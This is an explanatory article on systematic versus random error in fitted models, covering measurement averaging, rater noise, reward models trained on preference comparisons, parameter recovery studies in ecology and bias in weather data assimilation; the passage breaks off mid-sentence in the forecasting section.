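# Systematic and random errors in training signals: from data assimilation to reward models

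## What makes an error systematic rather than random?

Measurement error is the difference between a measured value and the true one, and it has two components. Random error, or noise, varies independently between repeated observations and averages to zero over many of them. Systematic error, or bias, recurs in the same way under the same conditions, so repeating the observation does not remove it. For example, if a kitchen scale jitters by a few grams and its zero is set five grams too high, averaging fifty weighings of the same flour will remove most of the jitter but will neither remove nor reveal the five-gram offset.

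The distinction matters wherever people fit a model to imperfect observations. Weather centres do this when they combine a forecast with readings from satellites, balloons and ground stations. AI developers do it when they train a model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then use its scores to train a chatbot. In both cases, a large volume of data reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones, which can distort the fitted model.

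JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable ...". Random error varies unpredictably. According to the committee's notes, random error is measured relative to the average that an infinite number of repetitions would give, which can be estimated from the repetitions themselves. Systematic error is measured relative to the true value, or a measurement standard good enough to substitute for it, which the repetitions can't supply. Once the size of a systematic error is known, it can be corrected.

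### The error of an average

Write a single observation as

y = h(θ) + b + ε

Here θ (theta) is the unknown quantity and y is the reading. The observation operator h converts the unknown into what a perfect instrument would show. For a thermometer in the air, h changes nothing, since the reading is already a temperature. A weather satellite measures radiation, so its h calculates how much radiation an atmosphere with given temperatures would emit. The systematic error is b. The random error is ε (epsilon), which has an average of zero and a typical size, or standard deviation, of σ.

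Now take n observations of the same quantity under the same conditions and average them. The error of the average is b plus the mean of the n random errors. Square it and take the expected value: the cross term vanishes because the random errors average to zero, and the variance of a mean of n independent errors is σ²/n. So

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

Suppose σ = 1 and b = 0.2.

| Observations (n) | Noise part, σ²/n | Bias part, b² | Root mean squared error |
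|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Suppose each reading has a bias of 0.2 and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The bias hardly matters for a single reading, but averaging reduces only the noise. The two contribute equally to the error of the average at 25 readings, and beyond that the bias contributes more. More data cannot bring the root-mean-square error below 0.2, but the reported precision keeps improving. With 10,000 readings, an analyst who looks only at the scatter will compute a standard error of 0.01 and report a 95% interval of about ±0.02, while the true value is about 0.2 from the estimate, ten times the half-width of the interval.

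Psychologists apply the same sum to human judgement. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak he suspected that noise was a more severe source of error than bias in many situations. This is compatible with the table, because a defendant usually gets one judge and an insurance customer one underwriter, so n is 1 and averaging doesn't reduce the noise. A dataset that pools thousands of judgements is nearer the bottom row. Kahneman also pointed out that psychologists use "bias" in a second sense, for a mechanism inside a person that produces a particular kind of mistake. In the sum, bias means only the average error, whatever its cause.

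*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates the two components of error with shots at a target. One team's shots land in a tight cluster away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the team shares a rifle with a bent sight. Another team's shots scatter widely around the centre. From the back of the targets, where the holes show but the bull's-eye does not, a viewer can still tell which team scattered its shots, but not whether a tight cluster was on the centre.

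In the equation, the spread of the readings depends only on σ, and h(θ) and b appear only as a sum, so the readings alone can't separate them. For example, a thermometer that reads 0.2° too high gives the same readings at a true temperature of 20.0° as an unbiased one gives at 20.2°.

### What counts as a repetition

If each shooter instead has a separate rifle, with its sight bent in its own direction, the team's shots scatter, even though every rifle is as faulty as before. NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, a guide from the US standards institute, states the general point that a "random" component may become a "systematic" one, and vice versa, when someone uses the quantity differently.

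People who score essays or chatbot answers are like the rifles. Suppose a rater marks everything half a point too low. Within that rater's own labels the harshness is bias, because asking again brings the same half point. Across a large pool of raters, some harsh and some lenient, it is one draw from a distribution, and it averages out with the rest. Let the raters' personal offsets have an average of μ and a variance of τ², and let each rater's slips from one occasion to the next have a variance of σ². If m raters each score the same answer k times, and the slips are independent, the expected squared error of the overall mean is

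μ² + τ²/m + σ²/(mk)

Asking the same raters again raises k, which reduces only the error from occasional slips. Recruiting more raters reduces the error from both slips and personal offsets. Neither changes μ, the harshness or leniency of the pool as a whole.

Kahneman and colleagues consider raters as a group, so they call one rater's constant harshness noise. Sunstein's example, in a UChicago News podcast, is a university where one professor is very reluctant to give an A and another is happy to. *How noisy is your company*, a review of their book in the management magazine strategy+business, defines three kinds of noise. Level noise is variation in the average responses of different people, such as the general severity of judges. Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram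 differently on different days. Econlib, an economics site, notes that only occasion noise occurs in a single individual, while the other two need several people who differ. In the formula above, τ² is level noise and σ² is occasion noise.

This variation can be large. In an example from the book that Nesterak brings up in the interview, executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but the actual figure was about 55%. The book excerpt describes software developers who estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, and whose two estimates differed by 71% on average. It also reports a study of asylum cases, assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant assigned to the 5% judge would gain little from a second hearing before the same judge. For that applicant, the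 judge's severity is a systematic error relative to the average judge, though a statistician looking at the whole court would classify it as noise. Comparing the judges also doesn't show whether the court as a whole admits too many people or too few.

### Raters who err together

Pooling raters helps to the extent that their errors are independent. Often they are not: raters may have had the same training, or the same misleading sentence may catch all of them. Suppose n raters score one item, each rater's error has variance σ², and any two raters' errors have correlation ρ (rho). The variance of the mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

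variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors of n raters each have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n. When ρ is 0, this is σ²/n. When ρ is 1, the average of a thousand raters has the same variance as a single rater. For values in between, adding raters brings the variance closer to ρσ² but never below it.

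To see how severe this is, we can ask how many independent raters would do equally well. Setting the formula equal to σ² divided by that number gives n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], which can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.3, ten raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and a hundred to 3.26, close to the limit of about 3.3. The same arithmetic applies to panels of AI judges, whose errors researchers have found to be correlated.

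A correlated error of this kind behaves as though it had a shared part, with variance ρσ², and an independent part for each rater. On a single item, the shared part acts like bias because it is the same for every rater. It may still average out over many items if the raters are jointly too generous to some answers and too harsh on others at random. In that case, judging more items reduces the shared part of the average error, but adding raters does not. If the shared error depends on a property of the items, such as their length, neither will remove it.

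### Constant and selective bias

A constant bias is the same for every observation. A selective bias appears only under some conditions. For example, a thermometer reads too high when the sun shines on it, or a rater marks fairly except when an answer flatters them. Selective bias is still systematic because it returns whenever the condition does, which fits JCGM's phrase about error that varies predictably. In the equation, b becomes b(x), where x stands for the conditions of the observation.

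Selective bias is harder to notice because it looks like noise unless someone has recorded the condition. Suppose a thermometer with σ = 1 reads 0.4° too high in sunlight and correctly in shade, and half the readings come from each. The average is 0.2° too high, as with the constant bias in the table, but the variance of the readings rises only from 1 to 1.04, which is too small a change to notice. Selective bias also takes more work to correct. One comparison with a trusted instrument can measure a constant offset to within the noise, while a selective bias requires one comparison in the sun and another in the shade.

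An error can also be systematic when the average is correct. If a thermometer reads 0.2° too high in the sun and 0.2° too low in the shade, the overall mean is right, but the measured difference between the sunny and shady sides of the street is 0.4° too large.

### Inverse problems and data assimilation

Working back from y to θ is an inverse problem, which means inferring the unknown causes or parameters of a system from observations of their effects. The forward direction is usually easier. Given the density of every tissue in a patient's head, a physicist can compute the X-ray shadows the head would cast, but a CT scanner has only the shadows and must recover the densities. In the textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*, Bach, Baptista and colleagues (2024) write the problem as y = G(u) + η, where G is the forward model, u is the unknown and η (eta) is the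 noise. They solve it with Bayes' theorem, starting with a prior, a distribution over the values of u that seemed plausible before the measurement, and reweighting each value by how probable it makes the observation. When the noise and the prior are both Gaussian (bell-shaped), the most probable u minimises the squared misfit to the data plus the squared distance from the centre of the prior, each divided by the corresponding variance. Bach and colleagues assume that the noise has an average of zero and a known distribution, so their equation has no bias term b. With this standard starting point, an unrecognised bias in the readings will shift the estimate of u.

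Data assimilation combines a model forecast with observations to estimate the state or parameters of a system, usually one that changes over time. Bach and colleagues describe its step-by-step form, called filtering, as a series of inverse problems with predictions in between. In the prediction step the model carries the latest estimate forward to the time of the next observations. The result is the background, the model's estimate before the observations are used. In the analysis step the forecaster corrects the background with the observations, and the corrected estimate, also called the analysis, is where the next prediction starts. The correction depends on the innovation, which is an observation minus what the background predicts for it. With one temperature and one thermometer,

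analysis = background + K × innovation

where K is the background's error variance divided by the sum of the background's and the thermometer's error variances. If the background is 10°, the thermometer reads 12° and the two variances are equal, then the innovation is 2°, K is ½ and the analysis is 11°. A noisier thermometer would get a smaller K. These weights deal sensibly with random error, but they depend only on variances, and a thermometer that always reads 0.2° too high may have a very small variance.

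### Reward models

A reward model is trained on judgements of outputs to predict a score, and developers then train another model, the policy, to obtain a high score. For a chatbot, the policy gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They need it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters commonly mark their preference between two responses on a scale of several points, and in work such as Anthropic's early RLHF studies, developers reduced the mark to a choice of one response over the other before training. AI models now supply some of the judgements, though Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest systems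 is unknown.

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry rule. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this rule. Developers often build the reward model by replacing the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number.

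Fitting a reward model is an inverse problem because it means inferring hidden scores from the choices they produce. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the reward as a latent utility that one can only infer from noisy comparisons. In the notation used for thermometers, θ is the set of parameters of the reward function, h is the Bradley–Terry rule and y is a choice, recorded as 1 or 0. The random error ε is the difference between y and the probability that y is 1. If 73 raters out of 100 prefer A to B, inverting the rule puts A's score ln(73/27), or about 1 point, above B's.

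The parallel is looser in one respect, because a satellite's observation operator comes from physics, while the Bradley–Terry rule is a guess about how people choose, and it is not always clear that a true score underlies their choices. Kahneman defined noise as unwanted variability and told Nesterak that nobody should want all film reviewers to be identical. When two raters disagree about a date, at least one has made an error, but two who disagree about a poem may both be reporting their tastes accurately.

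Comparing two responses cancels out a rater's constant harshness, which lowers both scores equally. Liu and colleagues point out that pairwise data identify only differences in reward, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. A bias that affects only one of the two responses does not cancel. Lambert's examples include preferring a response for its opening words, length, formatting or agreement with the user.

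Such habits can be hard to separate from good judgement, as a comparison that Liu and colleagues reproduce from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, shows. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered with only the name Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, in full sentences, with a reminder to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date, longer and more careful in tone, but the recorded choice does not show which of these properties led to the preference.

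## What do noise and bias do to recovered parameters?

The single choice in the PRISM example could not show which property of the answer the rater liked. A large set of observations made under varied conditions can reveal more. If no parameter values can fully reproduce a bias, part of it remains as a mismatch between the fitted model and the data. But if the bias affects the data exactly as a change in the parameters would, the model will fit the data well with the wrong parameter values. For least squares, a common fitting method, a short calculation shows how much of any bias ends up in the parameters.

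### How far a bias moves the parameters

In the equation y = h(θ) + b + ε, let y, b and ε now be vectors with one entry for each reading, and let θ contain one or more parameters. A matrix R, the noise covariance, describes the random errors. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the readings, and its other entries are zero if the errors are independent. Least squares finds the θ that minimises

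(y − h(θ))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − h(θ))

If the errors are independent, this is the sum of the squared misfits, each divided by the variance of that reading, so noisier readings count less.

Let J be the sensitivity of the predictions to the parameters. It has a row for each reading and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the change in one prediction when one parameter rises by one unit. If the fitted parameters differ from the true ones by a small amount Δθ, the predictions change by about JΔθ, and the remaining misfit is b + ε − JΔθ. At the minimum, the derivative of the weighted sum of squares is zero, which requires

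JᵀR⁻¹(b + ε − JΔθ) = 0

Solving for Δθ and averaging over the noise, which removes ε, gives

Δθ ≈ (JᵀR⁻¹J)⁻¹JᵀR⁻¹b

The formula is exact when the predictions are linear in θ.

Noise scatters the estimates around this shifted value with covariance (JᵀR⁻¹J)⁻¹. If we repeat the whole set of readings n times, JᵀR⁻¹J becomes n times larger, so the variance becomes n times smaller. The shift stays the same because JᵀR⁻¹b also becomes n times larger and the factors of n cancel. The covariance doesn't contain b, so an analyst who knows R and calculates a 95% interval from the covariance will get the same width with or without the bias. An analyst who estimates the noise from the residuals will get a somewhat wider interval if the bias has made them larger.

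Cosmologists call the shift the Fisher bias, because JᵀR⁻¹J is the Fisher matrix, a standard measure of how much information the data contain about the parameters. *Improving Photometric Galaxy Clustering Constraints With Cross-Bin Correlations* (2024) derives the formula for the shift assuming the systematic error is small. According to *Inverting Fisher biases for fast systematics exploration* (2026), the formula can also be a useful guide to larger shifts if the probability of the data varies smoothly with the parameters and the systematic error enters the data linearly.

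### A straight line with three readings

Take the model y = θx, with one reading at each of x = 1, 2 and 3 and equal noise in all of them. J is then the column (1, 2, 3) and the noise variance cancels, so

Δθ = (b₁ + 2b₂ + 3b₃) / 14

where 14 is 1² + 2² + 3². Suppose the instrument adds a constant offset b to every reading. The shift is 6b/14, or about 0.43b, which raises the fitted line by 0.43b, 0.86b and 1.29b at the three points. The data are higher by b everywhere, so the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted line, are 0.57b, 0.14b and −0.29b.

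| Bias at x = 1, 2, 3 | Shift in θ | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| b, b, b | 0.43b | 0.57b, 0.14b, −0.29b |
| c, 2c, 3c | c | 0, 0, 0 |
| b, b, −b | 0 | b, b, −b |

When the error is cx, the readings are (θ + c)x, the same as an unbiased instrument would give if the slope were θ + c. The fitted slope is therefore θ + c, and the residuals are zero. The error pattern in the last row is orthogonal to x, so it doesn't change the estimate of θ and appears entirely in the residuals.

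Most biases partly shift the fitted parameters and partly remain in the residuals. For the constant offset, the squared errors in the three readings add up to 3b², but the squared residuals add up to only 0.43b². The shift in the fitted slope therefore accounts for six sevenths of the squared error, even though a constant offset doesn't look much like a change of slope.

More data help the analyst detect errors that leave a pattern in the residuals. If the noise is as large as the offset b, three readings are too few to reveal a residual of 0.57b. With a hundred readings at each x, the noise in each average is only 0.1b and the pattern becomes clear. No number of readings at any x will reveal the proportional error. To detect it, the analyst would need information from outside the fit, such as an independent measurement of θ.

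The effect of a bias on the recovered parameters depends on the model. If we fit y = α + θx instead, the intercept α absorbs the whole constant offset and the slope θ is correct. The same thing happens when astronomers use exploding stars to study the expansion of the universe. *Effects of Systematic Uncertainties on the Supernova Determination of Cosmological Parameters* shows that a constant error in the stars' measured brightness goes entirely into a nuisance parameter, one that the fit requires but nobody is trying to learn, and doesn't affect the cosmological parameters. But extra parameters also make residuals less useful for detecting bias, because a curve with three adjustable parameters can pass through any three readings, however biased they are.

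In data assimilation, the background limits the shift caused by bias as well as the effect of noise. With one thermometer and a weight K of ½, as in the earlier example, a reading 0.2° too high makes the analysis 0.1° too high. Forecasters therefore try to remove known biases from observations before or during assimilation. The same kind of calculation applies to preferences, where J describes how the predicted choices respond to the reward model's parameters.

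### Forest measurements with known errors

With real data, nobody knows the true parameters, so it is hard to tell whether bias in the data has shifted the fitted values. In a parameter recovery test, researchers instead generate data from known parameters, add errors and compare the fitted values with the known ones.

Lasslop, Reichstein and colleagues (2008), in *Influences of observation errors in eddy flux data on inverse model parameter estimation*, ran such a test for the instruments that measure the exchange of carbon dioxide and water vapour between a forest and the air. They used three models of increasing complexity. The simplest is a light-response curve:

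net CO₂ flux = −αβL / (αL + β) + γ

L is the sunlight, α describes how efficiently the leaves use light, β is the rate of photosynthesis in very strong light, and γ is respiration, the carbon dioxide that the ecosystem gives off. The minus sign is there because photosynthesis removes carbon dioxide from the air. The next model adds evaporation and a fourth parameter that links it to photosynthesis. The most complex model, BETHY, simulates photosynthesis, water and energy in detail and has 21 adjustable parameters.

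Lasslop and colleagues first fitted each model to real half-hourly measurements from a beech forest at Hainich in Germany and a conifer plantation at Loobos in the Netherlands, with a separate fit for each of ten two-week periods per site. They then treated the fitted parameters as the truth, ran the model to produce error-free data, added errors, and fitted the model again. This gave 20 data sets with random errors and 20 with systematic errors for each model. Since the same model generated and fitted the data, any failure to recover the parameters had to come from the added errors or the fitting procedure.

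The random errors came from the real measurements. For each half-hour, the researchers estimated the noise as the difference between the measured flux and the value expected from measurements in similar weather up to seven days before or after. Larger fluxes had larger random errors, so the researchers compared a fit that weighted every reading equally with one that gave noisier readings less weight.

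The systematic error was a reduction of the night-time fluxes by 10, 20 or 40% of their average. Real measurements can have this kind of selective bias when air conditions at night are unfavourable.

Under random error, the true values were usually within the 95% intervals, and the average ratio of fitted to true values did not differ significantly from 1. With weights based on the noise, the average estimate of each parameter in the two simpler models was within 5% of the true value. Compared with equal weights, these weights also made the estimates more precise, shortening the average intervals for the light-response curve by 10 to 24%. For BETHY, they generally brought the parameters closer to their true values.

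Lasslop and colleagues found that, in the two simpler models, systematic error left the true values outside the intervals, which widened only slightly. In the light-response curve, the estimates of α and γ were too low, and a larger night-time error made them worse. The estimates of β were too high in some periods and too low in others. In the model with evaporation, all four estimates were too low, but they were closer to the truth than in the light-response curve because the evaporation data added information about photosynthesis.

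The equation for the light-response curve helps explain this pattern. At night L is zero and the equation reduces to flux = γ, so if the night-time readings are 20% too low, a γ that is 20% too low fits them perfectly. During the day, the lower γ makes the predicted uptake of carbon dioxide too large, so fitting reduces α to compensate, which lowers the predicted photosynthesis. Lasslop and colleagues expected β to fall for the same reason, but the change in γ was probably too small to show up in the much larger values of β.

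The intervals for these two models were calculated by bootstrapping, which also cannot detect a bias of this kind. Bootstrapping draws new samples from the readings, 500 in this case, refits the model to each and measures how much the parameters vary. All the samples contain the same night-time error, so the refitted parameters are close to one another but all wrong in the same direction.

The experiment shows convincingly how a bias of a given size would affect the parameters, but it does not show that real instruments have biases of that size. It also assumed a perfect model. Lasslop and colleagues pointed out that a flaw in the model's structure could bias the parameters in much the same way.

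### When one kind of data far outnumbers another

Automatic sensors can take thousands of readings while a field team measures a few trees. When researchers fit an ecosystem model to both sets of data, the model often fits the scarce data poorly, and they commonly respond by giving the plentiful data less weight. Cameron, Hartig and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in calibrating models with multiple unbalanced constraints*, tested whether the imbalance caused the poor fit.

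They built a deliberately simple model that tracks carbon in vegetation, roots and soil, and used it to simulate 2,048 days of data on the net exchange of carbon dioxide with the air, the carbon in the vegetation and the carbon in the soil. In some runs they kept only six of the vegetation readings. They also introduced two systematic errors, separately and together. They made the model flawed by removing the roots from the version they were fitting, and biased the data by multiplying all the soil readings by 0.8.

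| Systematic error | Result with 2,048 vegetation readings | Result with six vegetation readings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Parameters recovered | Parameters recovered, with more uncertainty |
| Roots missing from the model | Wrong parameters, good fit to all data | Wrong parameters, poor predictions for vegetation |
| Soil readings 20% too low | Wrong parameters, good fit to all data | Wrong parameters, poor predictions for vegetation |
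| Both | Not tested | Worst predictions for vegetation |

The imbalance alone only widened the uncertainty. The systematic errors produced wrong parameters even when each of the three kinds of data had 2,048 readings, although the model still fitted all three well in that case. For example, the fit compensated for the missing roots by more than doubling the vegetation turnover parameter from its true value of 1,440 days. Cameron and colleagues describe such estimates as "confidently wrong". With real data, a researcher would have regarded these fits as successful.

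A simpler case shows how data volume matters once there is a bias. Suppose 2,048 readings of some quantity are too high by b and six others are unbiased, all with equal noise. The average of all the readings is too high by 2048b/2054, or 0.997b. Giving the two sets equal total weight reduces the error to 0.5b, but only because the larger set is the biased one. If the six readings were biased instead, the same reweighting would increase the error from 0.003b to 0.5b.

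Cameron and colleagues object to reweighting on similar grounds, arguing that the reliability of one data set can't depend on how many readings another contains. They recommend looking for the error itself, and propose a test in which a researcher keeps the scarce data fixed, adds the plentiful data in steps, and refits the model each time. In their simulations with a correct model, the predictions for all three outputs improved as data were added. With the roots missing from the model, the predictions for vegetation got worse once there were more than 32 readings of each plentiful kind. The same pattern appeared when they compared the predictions with simulated observations instead of the truth, which means researchers could use the test on real data. But the test depends on a conflict between the data sets, so it would not have detected the error in the balanced runs, where wrong parameters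 fitted everything.

They also allowed for systematic error in the fit by giving each of the three outputs an adjustable offset and multiplier. This widened the uncertainty, moved most parameters closer to their true values, and made the model predict vegetation much better. However, the soil turnover estimate moved further from its true value. A general correction like this isn't based on which error is present, so part of it can be applied in the wrong place.

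In an earlier experiment by four of the same researchers, imbalance increased the parameter error when the model was wrong. Oberpriller, Cameron and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust statistical inference for complex computer models*, simulated data with a forest model, then altered several of its processes before refitting it. The average parameter error was below 0.02% with the original model. With the altered model, it was about 1.7% when there were equal amounts of data on photosynthesis and evaporation, and about 5% when the evaporation data were ten times scarcer. In the later study by Cameron and colleagues, however, unbalanced data left the parameters closer to the truth, if anything.

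The formula for the shift allows either outcome, because using less of one kind of data changes the compromise between conflicting readings and may move it towards the truth or away from it. This may also be why reweighting reduced the parameter error of the altered forest model but slightly increased that of the correct one. In both experiments, though, the stated uncertainty became unreliable. In the forest experiment, the altered model's prediction errors were roughly 40 to 150 times the fit's estimated standard deviation.

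### Errors in the model itself

The missing roots are an example of model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the model's output that remains even at the best parameter values. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed estimating this difference along with the parameters, and demonstrated their method on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. In the notation used here, they write each reading as

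y = h(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where δ(x) (delta) is the discrepancy under conditions x. Least squares only uses the gap between the data and the model's predictions, so a discrepancy δ moves the parameters in the same way as a measurement bias b of equal size.

A 2016 talk by one of the two statisticians contains an example small enough to check by hand. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, imagines a machine that turns effort x into work. The model is the straight line y = θx, and the true efficiency θ is 0.65. In reality, friction wastes more of the effort as x increases, and the work done is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 1, the loss is only about 5%. O'Hagan fitted the straight line to simulated readings over three ranges of effort and obtained these estimates of θ, with their spread in brackets:

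| Number of readings | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the last column, the estimate hardly changes as the number of readings grows, but its spread shrinks. With 11 readings, the true value is about 5 spreads from the estimate, and with 91 it is about 17. The fit with 31 readings over the lowest range came close to 0.65 by luck, since unlimited data over the same range would give 0.605. The estimate also depends on which range the readings cover, because friction distorts them more at high effort.

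How much this matters depends on the purpose of the fit. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters, whose true values are of interest, from tuning parameters, which people adjust only to make the model fit reality better. A wrong tuning parameter is harmless as long as the predictions are good enough, but they may fail under new conditions. In another of his examples, an object heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Using readings from early in the process, the estimated time of the peak temperature was 5.00, while the true time was 2.24. Using readings over a longer period improved the estimate of the peak but worsened the estimate of the initial heating rate.

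Kennedy and O'Hagan describe δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves that favours smooth ones. For the machine, this makes the range of plausible values of θ much wider. The range no longer narrows around a wrong value as the data increase, though in O'Hagan's example it still misses the true value, 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate, and more readings improve them further but don't improve predictions outside that range.

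The data still determine only the sum of h(x, θ) and δ(x). For any θ, however implausible, some δ makes the sum match reality exactly. An efficiency of 0.65 with losses from friction and an efficiency of 0.5 with unexplained gains can describe the same machine. Statisticians say that θ is not identifiable. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), an analyst's assumptions about δ can therefore affect the estimate of θ regardless of the amount of data.

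Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the machine's true efficiency only when they gave δ a realistic prior. As O'Hagan describes it, they used what an engineer would know about friction: losses are zero at zero effort, start with zero slope, and grow as effort increases. These restrictions rule out mysterious gains as an explanation of the data. They could not have derived the restrictions from the readings alone.

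*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) describes another solution, which Plumlee proposed in 2017. It requires the discrepancy δ to be orthogonal to the gradient of the model, so δ can't contain anything that looks like a change in the parameters. This makes θ identifiable, but only by assigning everything ambiguous to θ. For the machine with readings spread evenly over efforts of 0.1 to 4, the estimate would approach 0.565, the slope of the best-fitting line, rather than the true efficiency of 0.65. The method therefore suits a user who wants the best-fitting line, but not one who wants the efficiency.

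### Noise that does not average away

So far, the noise has averaged zero and affected only y, and the data have been informative enough to determine the parameters. When these conditions fail, random errors can shift the estimates or take an impractical amount of data to average out.

Noise in the inputs is a common case. Suppose y depends on x with slope θ, but the analyst records w = x + u instead of x, where u is random error that is independent of x and of the noise in y. Let x have variance σₓ² and u have variance σᵤ². The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w, and with a large sample it approaches

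θ × σₓ² / (σₓ² + σᵤ²)

The fraction that multiplies θ is the attenuation factor. It is below 1 when there is input noise, so the estimated slope is biased towards zero. The noise stretches the cloud of points horizontally without changing its height, which makes the fitted line flatter. If the standard deviation of u is half that of x, the factor is 0.8 and the slope is 20% too small. More readings will make the analyst more certain of this slope but won't correct the bias.

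The result is different if the true value varies around the recorded one. Suppose an epidemiologist assigns everyone in a district the district's average exposure to air pollution, w. Each person's real exposure is x = w + u, where u is independent of w and averages to zero. Then

y = θw + θu + ε

The term θu adds noise to y, which makes the slope less precise but does not bias it. This is Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. It occurs when true values scatter around an assigned value, unlike the error that causes attenuation, where measurements scatter around the true value.

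Berkson error causes no bias in a straight-line fit but can bias a curve. If y depends on x², its average at a recorded value of w is proportional to w² + σᵤ², because squaring makes deviations in either direction positive. The order of calculation matters for the same reason. Suppose the true value is 10 and the readings have a standard deviation of 2. Squaring each reading and then averaging gives about 104, however many readings there are, while averaging first and then squaring gives a result that approaches 100 as readings are added. In a well-behaved nonlinear fit with noise only in y, the resulting bias usually shrinks as the data increase.

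Lasslop and colleagues expected skewed errors to bias the parameters as well. Whether they do depends on the fitting method. Suppose an error is −1 two thirds of the time and +2 one third of the time. Its average is zero, so the average of the readings approaches the true value, and linear least squares is unbiased for the same reason. But the median error is −1, so a method that minimises absolute instead of squared deviations will approach a value that is 1 too low. Lasslop and colleagues tried both methods on their forest data and found no significant difference in the recovered parameters, probably because the errors were nearly symmetrical once they had adjusted for the size of the flux.

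When Lasslop and colleagues related the noise to the size of the flux, they used the modelled flux because a measured flux that is low by chance would seem more precise and receive too much weight. Suppose the true flux is 10, half the readings are 8 and half are 12, and the analyst assumes that the standard deviation is proportional to the reading. The weights are then proportional to 1/64 and 1/144, and the weighted average is 9.2, even with unlimited data.

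In an ill-posed problem, small errors in the data cause large errors in the solution. Suppose one instrument measures θ₁ + θ₂ and another measures θ₁ + 1.01θ₂. The only way to find θ₂ is to subtract the first reading from the second and divide by 0.01, which multiplies any error in the difference by 100. If the noise in each reading has standard deviation σ, the estimate of θ₂ has standard deviation 141σ. Averaging can reduce this to σ, but it takes about 20,000 readings from each instrument. A bias in one instrument is also multiplied by 100, and averaging more readings doesn't reduce it.

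Analysts usually add a prior to ill-posed problems. This reduces random error but adds bias, because it pulls the estimates towards the centre of the prior. Weighting the data correctly can also help. When Lasslop and colleagues first fitted the two simpler models to real measurements, equal weights produced negative values of α in some periods, which would mean that leaves give off carbon dioxide in response to light. Weights based on the noise produced reasonable values.

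## How do weather forecasters detect bias and trace its source?

Weather forecasters never learn the true state of the atmosphere, unlike researchers running a parameter recovery test, who choose the true values themselves. But forecasters compare a forecast with new observations several times a day and can record the differences. A long record of this kind comes from ERA-40, a reconstruction of the weather from 1957 to 2002. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced it by running one fixed assimilation system over the historical observations in six-hour steps.

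Both the observations and the forecasts have biases. Dee writes in *Bias and data assimilation* that the biases in satellite observations are often larger than the useful signal. Sunlight biases the readings from radiosondes, the instrument packages that weather balloons carry, by warming their thermometers. Forecast models also have systematic errors because they simplify clouds and the layer of air near the ground. Carrassi, Vannitsem and Nicolis (2008) show in *Model error and sequential data assimilation* that a model with wrong parameters can turn an unbiased starting point into a biased forecast, and that over short periods the average error grows in proportion to time.

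### How bias reaches the analysis

Let x be the true state of the atmosphere and x + f the background, so that f is the background's error. An observation is y = h(x) + e, where e is its total error, both systematic and random. This includes any mistake in h, such as an error in calculating how much radiation a satellite should receive. If f is small, h(x + f) is about h(x) + Hf, where H is the sensitivity of the predicted readings to the state, as J was for the parameters. Subtracting this from y gives

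innovation ≈ e − Hf

The analysis adds K times the innovation to the background, so its error is f + K(e − Hf). After collecting terms and averaging over many analyses, the random errors disappear and the biases remain:

mean analysis error ≈ K × (observation bias) + (I − KH) ×

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

With one temperature and one thermometer, H is 1, and the bias of the analysis is a weighted average of the observation bias, with weight K, and the background bias, with weight 1 − K. Setting K to 0 removes the observation bias by ignoring the observation, but leaves the full background bias, and setting K to 1 does the reverse. If the two biases have opposite signs, some value of K will make them cancel, but a forecaster would need to know their relative sizes to find it. If the observation and the background are both 1° too high, the analysis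 will be 1° too high whatever the value of K.

Dee plots a case with an unbiased observation and a background whose bias is as large as its noise. Both have noise with standard deviation σ, and the background bias is also σ. The squared error of the analysis is its squared bias plus its noise variance:

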